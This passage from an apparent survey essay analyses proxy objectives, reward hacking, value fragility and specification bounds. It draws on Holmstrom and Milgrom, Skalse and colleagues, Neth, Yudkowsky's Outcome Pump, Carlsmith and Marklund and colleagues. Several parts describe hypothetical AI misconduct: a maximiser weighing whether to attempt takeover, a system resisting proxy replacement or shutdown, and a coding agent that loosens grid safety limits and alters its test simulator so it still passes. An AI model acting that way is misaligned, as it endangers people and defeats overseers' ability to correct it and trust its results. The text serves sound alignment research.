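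The same analysis applies to the happy-human maximiser. In a world of happy humans kept in jars, a designer who thinks no extra happiness could replace autonomy would lose an enormous amount, while a hedonist would lose nothing, because autonomy was never one of the attributes she valued.

Economists had already studied the problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides limited attention between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. They prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This remedy relies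 on people's willingness to do some work without a bonus and to divide their time as the employer asks, which a maximiser with no objective lacks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that bonuses become more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility by making every attribute compete for the budget. In practice, protecting its users' community can be of some help to a recommendation system that earns money from them, since unhappy people may leave. That benefit would disappear if the system found a way to keep them watching while they were miserable.

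*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to AI and calls reward hacking "a structural inevitability". Part of its argument is that, because tools can be combined, the number of aspects of quality that matter grows faster than the number of tools, while testing effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. For example, 10 tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so a developer who tests one pair per tool covers 22 per cent of the pairs in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. The paper assumes this growth as an axiom, so its conclusion is only as secure as that assumption. Leaving an aspect of quality untested also does harm only if the system can raise its score by sacrificing that aspect and people mind losing it. In the example where people value all four attributes equally, the system ignores half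 of them without defeating anyone's purpose.

### Proxies that mention everything

Designers who listed every attribute people care about would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with each of these attributes but may weight them differently than people do. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the AI may buy the cheapest ingredients and satisfy nobody.

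A system that maximises such a proxy will at least reach the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible worlds where raising one attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded above and below, some tradeoff proxy is certain to push utility to a given level or lower if and only if some world on the frontier has utility that low. In the example with squares, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a utility of 10, so some proxy that rewards all four attributes lowers utility further than the one that leaves two out.

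Designers would have to make an extreme error to write that proxy. If they gave revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being, the system would end at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19. Ten times the weight would reduce utility to 15.5, slightly worse than at the start. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible world only if the set of feasible worlds has an unusual shape. In the example, the worst world is (0, 0, 0, 0), which every tradeoff proxy ranks last.

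### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the attributes and the budget and ask whether raising a policy's score on a proxy could ever lower its true reward. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

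J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One pair of policies is enough if the two functions rank them in opposite orders. If one function ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't, that pair doesn't count.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any difference in that proxy is at least 1, and the kitchen can change the owner's total by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse the difference.

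This holds only if each policy always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can also act at random, a worse policy can earn a higher proxy reward. For example, a policy that always cleans just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, earns an average proxy reward of 0.9 but an average true reward of 1.8.

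Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable on a set of policies if no switch between policies in the set raises one reward while lowering the other. They prove that when the set includes all stochastic policies, those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and moving a policy in that direction raises its reward. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other, and the set of all stochastic policies always includes policies where that change is possible. The result also holds if the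 set includes only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward.

If the set of policies is finite, it may contain none in the harmful direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without ranking them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that their proof works only if the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any two reward functions that each distinguish between the policies must rank every pair the same way or every pair in opposite ways.

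The main theorem shows only that there is a pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders, not that training will ever move a system from the better one to the worse one. Some pairs meet the definition because a policy with a poor proxy score does wonderful things. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. In the example with squares, a proxy that weighted the attributes 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 would rank some pairs of worlds wrongly, but maximising it would bring utility to within 0.0002 of the best possible.

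*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's current behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The harmless error of 0.01 would not count under this definition, because the test is whether people end up worse off than before.

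### Neth's balance conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth looks for conditions that predict this kind of harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), he argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it shows only that optimisation would be very harmful if the minimums were low enough, and they may not be. He considers a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where neither can fall below 0 and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. The condition holds, but a system that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends with a utility of about 4.25, because beauty reaches its minimum before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness.

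The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value. A bad proxy can surely harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, as there is when utility is the product of the four attributes.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible world with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.
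- **Actual Balance.** Some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

By the first theorem, maximising the proxy minimises all the unmentioned attributes. It therefore never leads to the best world under Minimal Balance, and it eventually leaves people worse off than they are now under Actual Balance. Neither condition depends on the choice of utility scale, because Minimal Balance depends only on which worlds are best and Actual Balance only on how worlds rank.

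Neth measures the harm in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the final world falls short of the best one, and *actual proxy loss* is how far it falls short of the present one. In the example with squares, these are 5.9 and 1.9. Finding out and maximising the true utility function would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than the ideal proxy loss.

Minimal Balance holds in that example, but Actual Balance doesn't, because a feasible world with no diversity and 5.8 of every other attribute has a utility of 17.3, above the starting 16. Maximising the proxy still leaves people worse off, because it eliminates well-being as well as diversity. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for harm. Harm follows if the present world is better than every feasible world where all the unmentioned attributes are at their minimums.

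As stated, Actual Balance requires an attribute so important that no feasible improvement elsewhere could make up for losing it. Neth's example is a university department that measures research success by counting publications. He thinks it plausible that no number of papers could make up for the papers being as insignificant as possible. Many people would say the same about autonomy, but the claim would be much less plausible for most other things a proxy might omit.

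### A dilemma for decision theory

Decision theory advises an agent to maximise a utility function, and Neth asks which one people should use in practice. A function broad enough to capture everything they value would be too complicated to write down. They could write down a narrow one, such as the amount of money they have, but maximising it would eventually go wrong. He concludes that procedures which tell people to maximise some measure of good consequences are often self-defeating in the long run. His examples are cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

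One response is that decision theory only requires people to have consistent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then guarantees a utility function, so nobody has to write one down. But an AI system could satisfy all the theorem's axioms and still kill everyone, and Neth replies that requiring only consistency gives people very little guidance, especially when they have to set goals for someone else.

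The dilemma is serious for designers who mean to give a powerful system one fixed proxy and leave it alone, but less serious for human procedures such as cost-benefit analysis. In the model, the system keeps reshaping the world until the proxy can't rise any further. A city that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between three flood defences makes one choice from a short list, and it needs only that the chosen defence isn't terrible in ways the analysis left out. A government that judged every decision by the same measure for fifty years would be closer to the model. Neth accepts that proxies can improve matters in the short run, and the theorems don't determine how long the short run lasts. The dilemma also doesn't count against decision theory as an account of what ideally rational agents do, since an agent that knew its full utility function wouldn't need a proxy.

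### Holding attributes fixed and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to their model can prevent the harm. For both, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that U and C are smooth and that, as an attribute grows, each extra unit adds no more value than the last and takes no fewer resources.

The first change is to make the system keep every attribute the proxy leaves out at its present level. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes exactly as people would with the others held at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. From (1, 1, 6, 6), which leaves some of the budget unused, the system could raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each, and utility would rise from 14 to 19.5. From (1, 1, 7, 7) it could gain nothing, because the whole budget is already in use. The method also requires a system that can avoid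 affecting things nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The second change is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough alone, because a system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In the worst case, the best option would be to switch it off immediately. The method therefore also needs the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as necessary to raise the mentioned ones.

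People then choose a proxy that counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and each small improvement in that proxy also improves true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7) these attributes are revenue and engagement. If the system overshot to (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) between two checks, diversity and well-being would be more sensitive, and people would switch the proxy to those. To guarantee improvement throughout, the system has to move slowly enough that people can change the proxy before optimising it does harm. The system also has to let them make the change, which a paperclip maximiser would resist.

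This guarantee can stop holding before utility reaches its maximum. At (3, 3, 3, 8.5), utility is 17.5 and the first three attributes are equally sensitive. A proxy that counts only two of them might lead the system to take resources from the third instead of the plentiful fourth, which would lower utility.

Combining the two changes solves this problem. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. The first step moves from (3, 3, 3, 8.5) to (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4), the second to (5, 5, 3, 6.4) and the third to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to a best feasible world.

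Neth objects that the method assumes away the problem that made people use proxies. To choose the right pair at each step, they have to be able to measure every attribute and know how much a small change in each would matter. If they could do that, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. The objection is fair, but the method requires somewhat less than a complete utility function, because people need to know only how their values compare near the present world, not how to rank distant worlds.

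Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People give the system the best proxy they can think of and watch whether life is getting better or worse overall. When life gets worse, they stop the system and look for a better proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that optimise less, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

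Neth admits that people may not be able to tell whether life is getting worse or, if it is, whether the system is the cause. The damage may also take time to appear. In the example with squares, people who noticed a decline only after utility had fallen by a fifth from its peak would stop the system at (7, 7, 1, 1), by which time it would have undone all the good it did.

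## How exact an objective would have to be

A fairly crude objective may be enough if people can watch a system and stop it in time. Otherwise, the objective has to be good enough from the start, and how exact it must be depends on whether a small mistake in it causes a small loss or a total one. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that small mistakes can cause a total loss. In 2026, two groups of researchers proved theorems relevant to this claim.

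### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The outcome then comes about without breaking any law of physics. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English. In his example, your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You show the pump her photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, far from the centre.

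The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it is made extremely unlikely by the pump. The button is meant to exclude outcomes you would hate, but it doesn't exclude one in which a burning beam kills you before you can reach it, because you never press the button in that future.

Suppose you forbid futures that scatter the building's materials over a wide area, and your mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could forbid that too, but each ban excludes only an outcome you have already thought of. You would also rather she came out unburned and without a terrifying experience. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but perhaps not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky asks whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor. He concludes that "there is no safe wish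 smaller than an entire human morality", because any of these preferences might distinguish a good way of getting her out from a bad one.

In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about how much information it takes to describe human values, and so how much a superintelligence's objective would have to specify. He says people have misread it as a claim that a superintelligence couldn't understand those values. He writes that a complete description of someone's judgments would be finite, but not necessarily small.

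### When a small wish is safe

Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong, as Yudkowsky's first example shows. He introduces the pump by having it make a coin land heads, a wish that involves no morality and seems safe. If an outcome has probability p, restricting the future to cases where it happens can make any other event at most 1/p times as likely. A wish for a less likely outcome therefore has to rule out more unwanted results. Heads has a probability of one half, so wishing for it can at most double the chance of a gas explosion. If your mother had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting out, wishing for her escape could make an explosion up to a billion times as likely.

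The strength of the setting also matters. Suppose that, without the pump, a neighbour has a one-in-ten chance of carrying your mother 50 metres from the centre of the building, and an explosion has a one-in-100,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to her distance, the rescue is still 5,000 times as likely as the explosion. If that chance doubles with every metre, the explosion becomes about a hundred billion times as likely as the rescue. Yudkowsky's example of a machine that dispenses money uses the weaker, proportional setting, in which ten times the money gives ten times the chance of avoiding a reset.

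The argument also assumes that only the wish determines which route the pump takes. A firefighter who hears "Get my mother out!" already objects to blowing up the house, so you don't have to rule that out in your request. Yudkowsky agrees that a genie who shared all your standards wouldn't need a detailed wish, or any wish at all.

The hardest premise to assess is that every value left out of the wish allows some bad route that scores better than the good ones. The theorems on omitted attributes showed that leaving something out does harm only under certain conditions. Here, leaving out Bach is harmless if no way of rescuing your mother affects his music. Yudkowsky includes it anyway because you can't predict which of your values you will need. That is a good reason for caution when the wish is ambitious and the pump is powerful, but it doesn't show that a smaller wish would fail.

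### Value fragility

In 2009 Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the whole future. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says readers tend to take from this the broader lesson of *value fragility*, that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible.

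Yudkowsky imagined agents that had almost every human value but lacked one. An agent without our dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a thriving civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. He claimed that several such omissions, though not all, would each destroy all value. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky went further elsewhere and suggested that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

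*Extremal Goodhart* is the nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond the familiar options, where a slightly wrong utility function may stop correlating with the true one. If that happens, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of a high score on the true one, and people should expect the resulting world to be about as good as one picked at random.

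This could happen without the objective getting any less accurate. Suppose an objective gives every world its true score, between 0 and 1, except that one world in a thousand gets a random score in that range. The best world has a true score of 0.99. If the system chooses from a thousand worlds, there is one wrong score, which has only about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 0.99. If it chooses from a million worlds, the error rate is the same, but there are a thousand wrong scores, and the chance that at least one exceeds 0.99 is above 99.99 per cent. When one does, the system picks a world whose score has nothing to do with its true value.

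This result depends on what the errors are like. By Sienicki and Sienicki's bound, if every score were within 0.01 of the truth, the system would lose at most 0.02, however many worlds it searched. Fragility therefore requires an objective that is badly wrong about some attainable world and rates that world near the top. It also requires a random world to be bad. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be content with a universe of paperclips, because nothing in it suffers.

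### Grace's doubts

The researcher Katja Grace isn't convinced that human value is fragile enough to make the problem hopeless. One reason is that the examples of this fragility involve somebody writing down a list of values and forgetting a whole item, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern machine-learning system also represents faces imperfectly, but it makes a different kind of mistake, and most of what it rates as very face-like would look like a face to us. Values that a system learned from data might likewise be somewhat wrong without lacking anything essential.

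The weak point in this comparison is that "most of the time" covers typical cases, whereas a maximiser looks for the most extreme one. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. A learned idea of a good future could fail in the same way. But a maximiser finds such an image only because it can search every possible arrangement of pixels. A system that chose among plans people might plausibly make would have far fewer chances to find a comparable future.

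Grace also questions the timing in the usual argument, in which an AI system takes over the world quickly and keeps its values for ever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. She points out that the world is already full of individuals and companies whose aims differ from everyone else's, and that laws and social pressure continually restrain them. Thought experiments can't show how well such forces would work on AI, because that depends on the relative size of competing effects.

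Fragility, meaning how much the outcome changes when someone changes the objective, is therefore a property of the whole process and not of human values alone. It may differ between a maximiser that nobody can correct and a system that people retrain every few months.

### What fragility adds to arguments about takeover

Carlsmith has since distinguished the roles of fragility in arguments about AI takeover. Fragility matters most directly to what an AI system would do with the world once it had control. If value is fragile, even a system with nearly human values might turn the world into something worthless.

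Fragility explains much less about why a system would try to take over. Suppose a takeover were certain to succeed and the system had no objection to the means. It might get 99 per cent of what it wanted from a world run by people and still gain something by seizing the last 1 per cent. The same could be true of a system whose values differed little from ours, and even of one with excellent values, unless those values included an objection to taking over.

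Fragility becomes relevant again when a takeover might fail, because the system might dislike a world optimised for people's values as much as they would dislike one optimised for its values. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and a world run by people at h. A maximiser would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was greater than h. If h is 0.99, it would need a chance above 99 per cent. If it considers the future people would create nearly worthless, with h at 0.01, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. People could raise h by credibly promising to leave the system some of what it values, and they would have to give up little if modest resources could satisfy it.

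A system could also care a little about how things go for people while its values differed from human ones in nearly every other respect. If it gave people even a small share of a very large universe, the result might be wonderful by human standards. Similarity to human values is therefore a poor guide to how the future would turn out for people.

### Would people be safe from each other?

Carlsmith asks why the argument from extremal Goodhart, that slightly different values lead to worthless outcomes under extreme optimisation, wouldn't apply to two people as well as to humans and machines. Some of his friends would endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as warnings, such as endless repetition of an ideal experience. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering have a great deal in common, yet the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer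 it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. This is a separate claim from fragility. Two people might begin with different opinions but end up with identical values, in which case they would want the same future even if fragility were true. Or their values might still differ a little but lead to similar futures, in which case fragility would be false. The conclusion that most people would hate each other's ideal universes assumes both that their values would still differ after reflection and that small differences matter enormously. Carlsmith calls the hope that everyone would agree a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

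Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd end. If only my exact values are safe, I should trust nobody else with the future. I shouldn't trust myself tomorrow either, because a book or a bout of indigestion might change my values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He believes a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

The comparison is a problem for anyone who applies the fragility argument only to machines. If a typical person's ideal future would be good by other people's standards, then some differences in values are harmless, and an AI system's differences might be among them. A defender can answer that people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and that an AI system may differ from all of us much more than we differ from one another. This may be right, but it replaces the claim that any small error is fatal with a claim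 about how large the errors will be. A defender could instead accept that no person would be safe either, and conclude that no human or machine should be allowed to optimise the whole universe alone.

### Every error, or every error at once

People who discuss fragility often slide between two claims that differ only in the order of their quantifiers, the words "every" and "some":

1. For every error in the objective, there is some level of optimisation that makes it dangerous.
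2. There is some level of optimisation that makes every error dangerous.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Similarly, every person has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother.

Two of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues define show the difference. A *Boltzmann optimiser* shifts probability gradually towards worlds with higher scores. It multiplies each world's initial probability by e^(kg), where g is the world's score and k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two worlds, a good one and a terrible one. The terrible one starts with odds of one to a million, but a faulty objective scores it higher by δ. Its odds are then e^(kδ) to a million, so it becomes the likelier world once kδ exceeds about 13.8. This takes a power of about 138 if δ is 0.1, and about 13,800 if δ is 0.001.

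For errors of this kind, the first claim holds because any margin above zero is dangerous at a high enough power. The second claim fails because, at any fixed power, the terrible world remains unlikely if the margin is small enough. The other optimiser puts all its probability on the highest-scoring world whenever k is above zero. Both claims hold for this optimiser, because even the smallest margin is fatal at every power above zero.

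Both claims make sense only for errors that rank a bad world highest, because neither holds for harmless errors, such as swapping the ranks of two mediocre worlds.

The order matters for what designers can do. If only the first claim is true, they can limit a system's power to suit the accuracy of its objective, and removing the worst errors lets them safely use a more powerful system. If the second is true, then beyond some level of power only a perfect ranking at the top is enough. The slogan that a slightly wrong objective loses everything depends on either the second claim or a prediction that AI systems will gain power faster than designers can remove errors.

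### Tests that a catastrophic objective can pass

Cross and colleagues ask what designers could learn by comparing a system's objective with their own before deploying it. In their setup, designers accept a system if the two objectives are similar enough, and its optimising power may then grow without limit. They call an objective catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level in that limit, whichever optimiser pursues the objective. This definition fits the first of the two claims because it concerns only the limit, so different catastrophic objectives can become harmful at different levels of power.

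In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. The designers score the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting scored 0 makes the trains collide. If they accept a system that disagrees with them about one setting in four, they might accept one that scores the first three correctly but gives the collision a 1. When there are finitely many worlds and people consider none of them perfect, any test that allows even one wrong score allows a catastrophic objective.

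A test can be more lenient if people consider some worlds perfect, because a catastrophic objective then has to both overrate the worst world and underrate every perfect one. If 100 worlds out of 1,000 are perfect, and people give at least three different scores overall, designers can exclude catastrophic objectives by keeping disagreement below 10.1 per cent. But this limit excludes only objectives that lead every optimiser to the worst world. An objective that scored a collision and the perfect worlds equally would lead some optimisers to the collision and others to a perfect world.

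Designers might require the two objectives to agree within a small tolerance on all but a tiny fraction of the worlds they sample. Cross and colleagues prove that, if worlds vary continuously, some catastrophic objective would pass any such test, however strict. They build one by adding a spike to the human value function at its worst point, so thin that the sampling almost always misses it.

The spike is a more elaborate version of the single absurd exception in the proof about familiar worlds, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't natural. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough to estimate how likely it is to produce such an objective, because how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues note that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or small as one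 likes.

### Counting the bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much designers would have to tell a highly capable system to make it safe. Its theorem concerns average results, so a single unusual objective isn't enough to prove it. The paper considers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieved them. The designers fix the objective in advance, without knowing exactly what environment the system will face. The system then learns the environment and maximises the objective in it.

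To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings will probably just fall over, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that expertly maximises a random objective might make the whole world unrecognisable. They call the best expected result under the first kind of ignorance the *contemporary value*, because it represents the world before anyone deploys the AI. The best expected result under the second is the *primordial value*, which they expect to be close to zero. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold set between these two values. If the threshold equals the contemporary value, any result worse than leaving the world alone is a catastrophe.

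The theorem gives the least information that the specified objective must carry about the designers' true one if average performance is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p measures attainability. For any given outcome, there is a chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome. D is a *divergence*, which measures in bits how far the safety threshold t is from a baseline b:

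D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results that go into it. In the simplest version of the theorem, where each outcome is either safe or unsafe, the baseline is the fraction of outcomes that are safe.

That version also shows why the two quantities combine as they do. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, and each outcome carries one of a million labels. The environment randomly determines one label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The system chooses whichever of these the objective ranks highest. Since the designers don't know which label will come up, their ranking has to work for all of them. Raising the chance that the top-ranked outcome for one label is safe from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.3 bits of information. Information about one label's outcomes doesn't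 help with another's, because each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the rest. The designers therefore need about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes.

Other invented values give very different totals:

| Safety threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Divergence | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | one in a million | 0.03 bits | 3.7 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in ten | 2.3 bits | 23 bits |
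| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | one in a million | 6.5 bits | 810 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | one in a billion | 499 bits | 62 gigabytes |

Requiring near-certain safety instead of even odds less than triples the information needed. The rarity of safe outcomes and the difficulty of attaining any particular one matter far more. Even so, 290 kilobytes is only about the length of a short novel, and 62 gigabytes fits on a phone. Developers train large language models on many terabytes of text, though most of it contains little information about what people value. The 290-kilobyte and 62-gigabyte totals are minimums, so supplying that much information would not guarantee safety.

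Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. They consider a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid and whose objective rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. In this example, an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of records in case most prove unattainable.

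The figure of terabytes also depends on the assumption that safe outcomes are extremely rare. Writing out one particular record may well take that much data, but the divergence depends on how hard it is to pick out *some* safe record. If one record in a thousand were safe, that would take only about 10 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, a divergence of one terabyte would require a baseline of about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all possible strings of data, since most strings are gibberish, but the theorem assumes this without justification.

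### What one outcome reveals about another

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who learned that a blackout in one city is bad would then learn nothing about whether an identical blackout that began a second later is bad. No human values are like this. For example, the short instruction "Don't tamper with the safety limits" rules out an enormous number of records at once.

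Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second theorem for systems that can generalise. They divide the outcomes into groups that the system knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of attaining *some* outcome in a group.

This can change the minimum greatly. Suppose each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable and each group contains a million outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then about 63 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the minimum falls from 290 kilobytes to less than 4 bits.

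Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is still unlikely to help much. They expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable, and consider an extreme case in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. Attaining the group is then exactly as hard as attaining any one member, so the bound doesn't fall.

But two outcomes can be equally likely to be attainable and still be attainable in different circumstances. Suppose two records of a well-run grid differ only in whether a storm arrives at noon or a minute later. People would value them equally, and each has the same tiny chance of being attainable, but which one is attainable depends on the weather. If all the records in which the lights stay on and nobody tampers with the sensors were grouped together, at least one of them would be attainable in almost any weather. The extreme case therefore leaves out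 the main way generalisation would help.

Their conclusion is less secure because the important failures fall into a few broad groups. They point out that designers can usually patch an objective against any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Yudkowsky makes the same argument with his burning building example. The second theorem also assumes the groups are already defined, but somebody has to supply the concept of tampering before the system can apply it. If the system learned the concept from evidence about what people value, the information in that evidence counts towards the total.

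Cross and colleagues (2026) assume very little about human values, but they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist. Marklund and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion, that every objective carrying too little information does badly on average, but their proof assumes that human values have hardly any pattern. Proving that real objectives are likely to be catastrophic would require a realistic account of how human values relate to one another and of the errors that training introduces, which neither paper provides.

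### Stopping short of the maximum

Both analyses leave room for mild optimisation of a flawed objective. Marklund and colleagues prove a companion result, Goldilocks' Law, about a system that starts by choosing at random among the best policies anyone could pick in ignorance, then shifts towards those that score higher on the specified objective. The optimisation pressure, λ, controls how far it shifts. The law holds whenever there is some chance that some of these policies are better than others. In that case, however little information the designers can convey, there is an objective within that limit and a pressure above zero that together improve on the contemporary value.

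If an objective contains any information about what people want, a gentle push towards higher scores on it favours better policies slightly more often than worse ones. When the push is very weak, the gain is proportional to how much the policies differ in true value.

An invented example shows how the benefit can disappear. Suppose a system has a million policies. Half have a true value of 0.6 and a score of 1. The rest have a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0, except for one disastrous policy with a true value of 0 and a score of 10. The system is a Boltzmann optimiser with power λ.

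| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the disastrous policy | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2 per cent | 0.54 |
| 1.25 | 11 per cent | 0.496 |
| 2 | 99 per cent | 0.005 |

Choosing at random is almost perfectly safe because the system would hardly ever find the disaster by accident. A pressure of 1 raises the expected value, but it also brings a chance of disaster that many people would refuse to accept. A pressure of 1.25 already does more harm than good, and a pressure of 2 makes disaster almost certain.

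The law guarantees only that some improvement is possible, and the improvement may be tiny. Designers can't use the law to work out which crude objective to choose or where to stop. In the example, they could calculate a safe pressure only if they knew about the disastrous policy, and then they could forbid it.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues note that these limits also reduce how useful a system can be. They suggest letting the system keep learning what people want as it acts, so designers don't have to supply all the information before it starts.

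## Knowing what was meant and acting on it

As soon as they hear the stories, many people object that a machine able to fill the galaxy with smiling faces would know a great deal about people, including that nobody who asked for happiness meant this. If the objection succeeds, designers hardly need to worry about how many bits it takes to describe human values, because a clever enough machine could infer whatever they left out.

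### Two letters from June 2006

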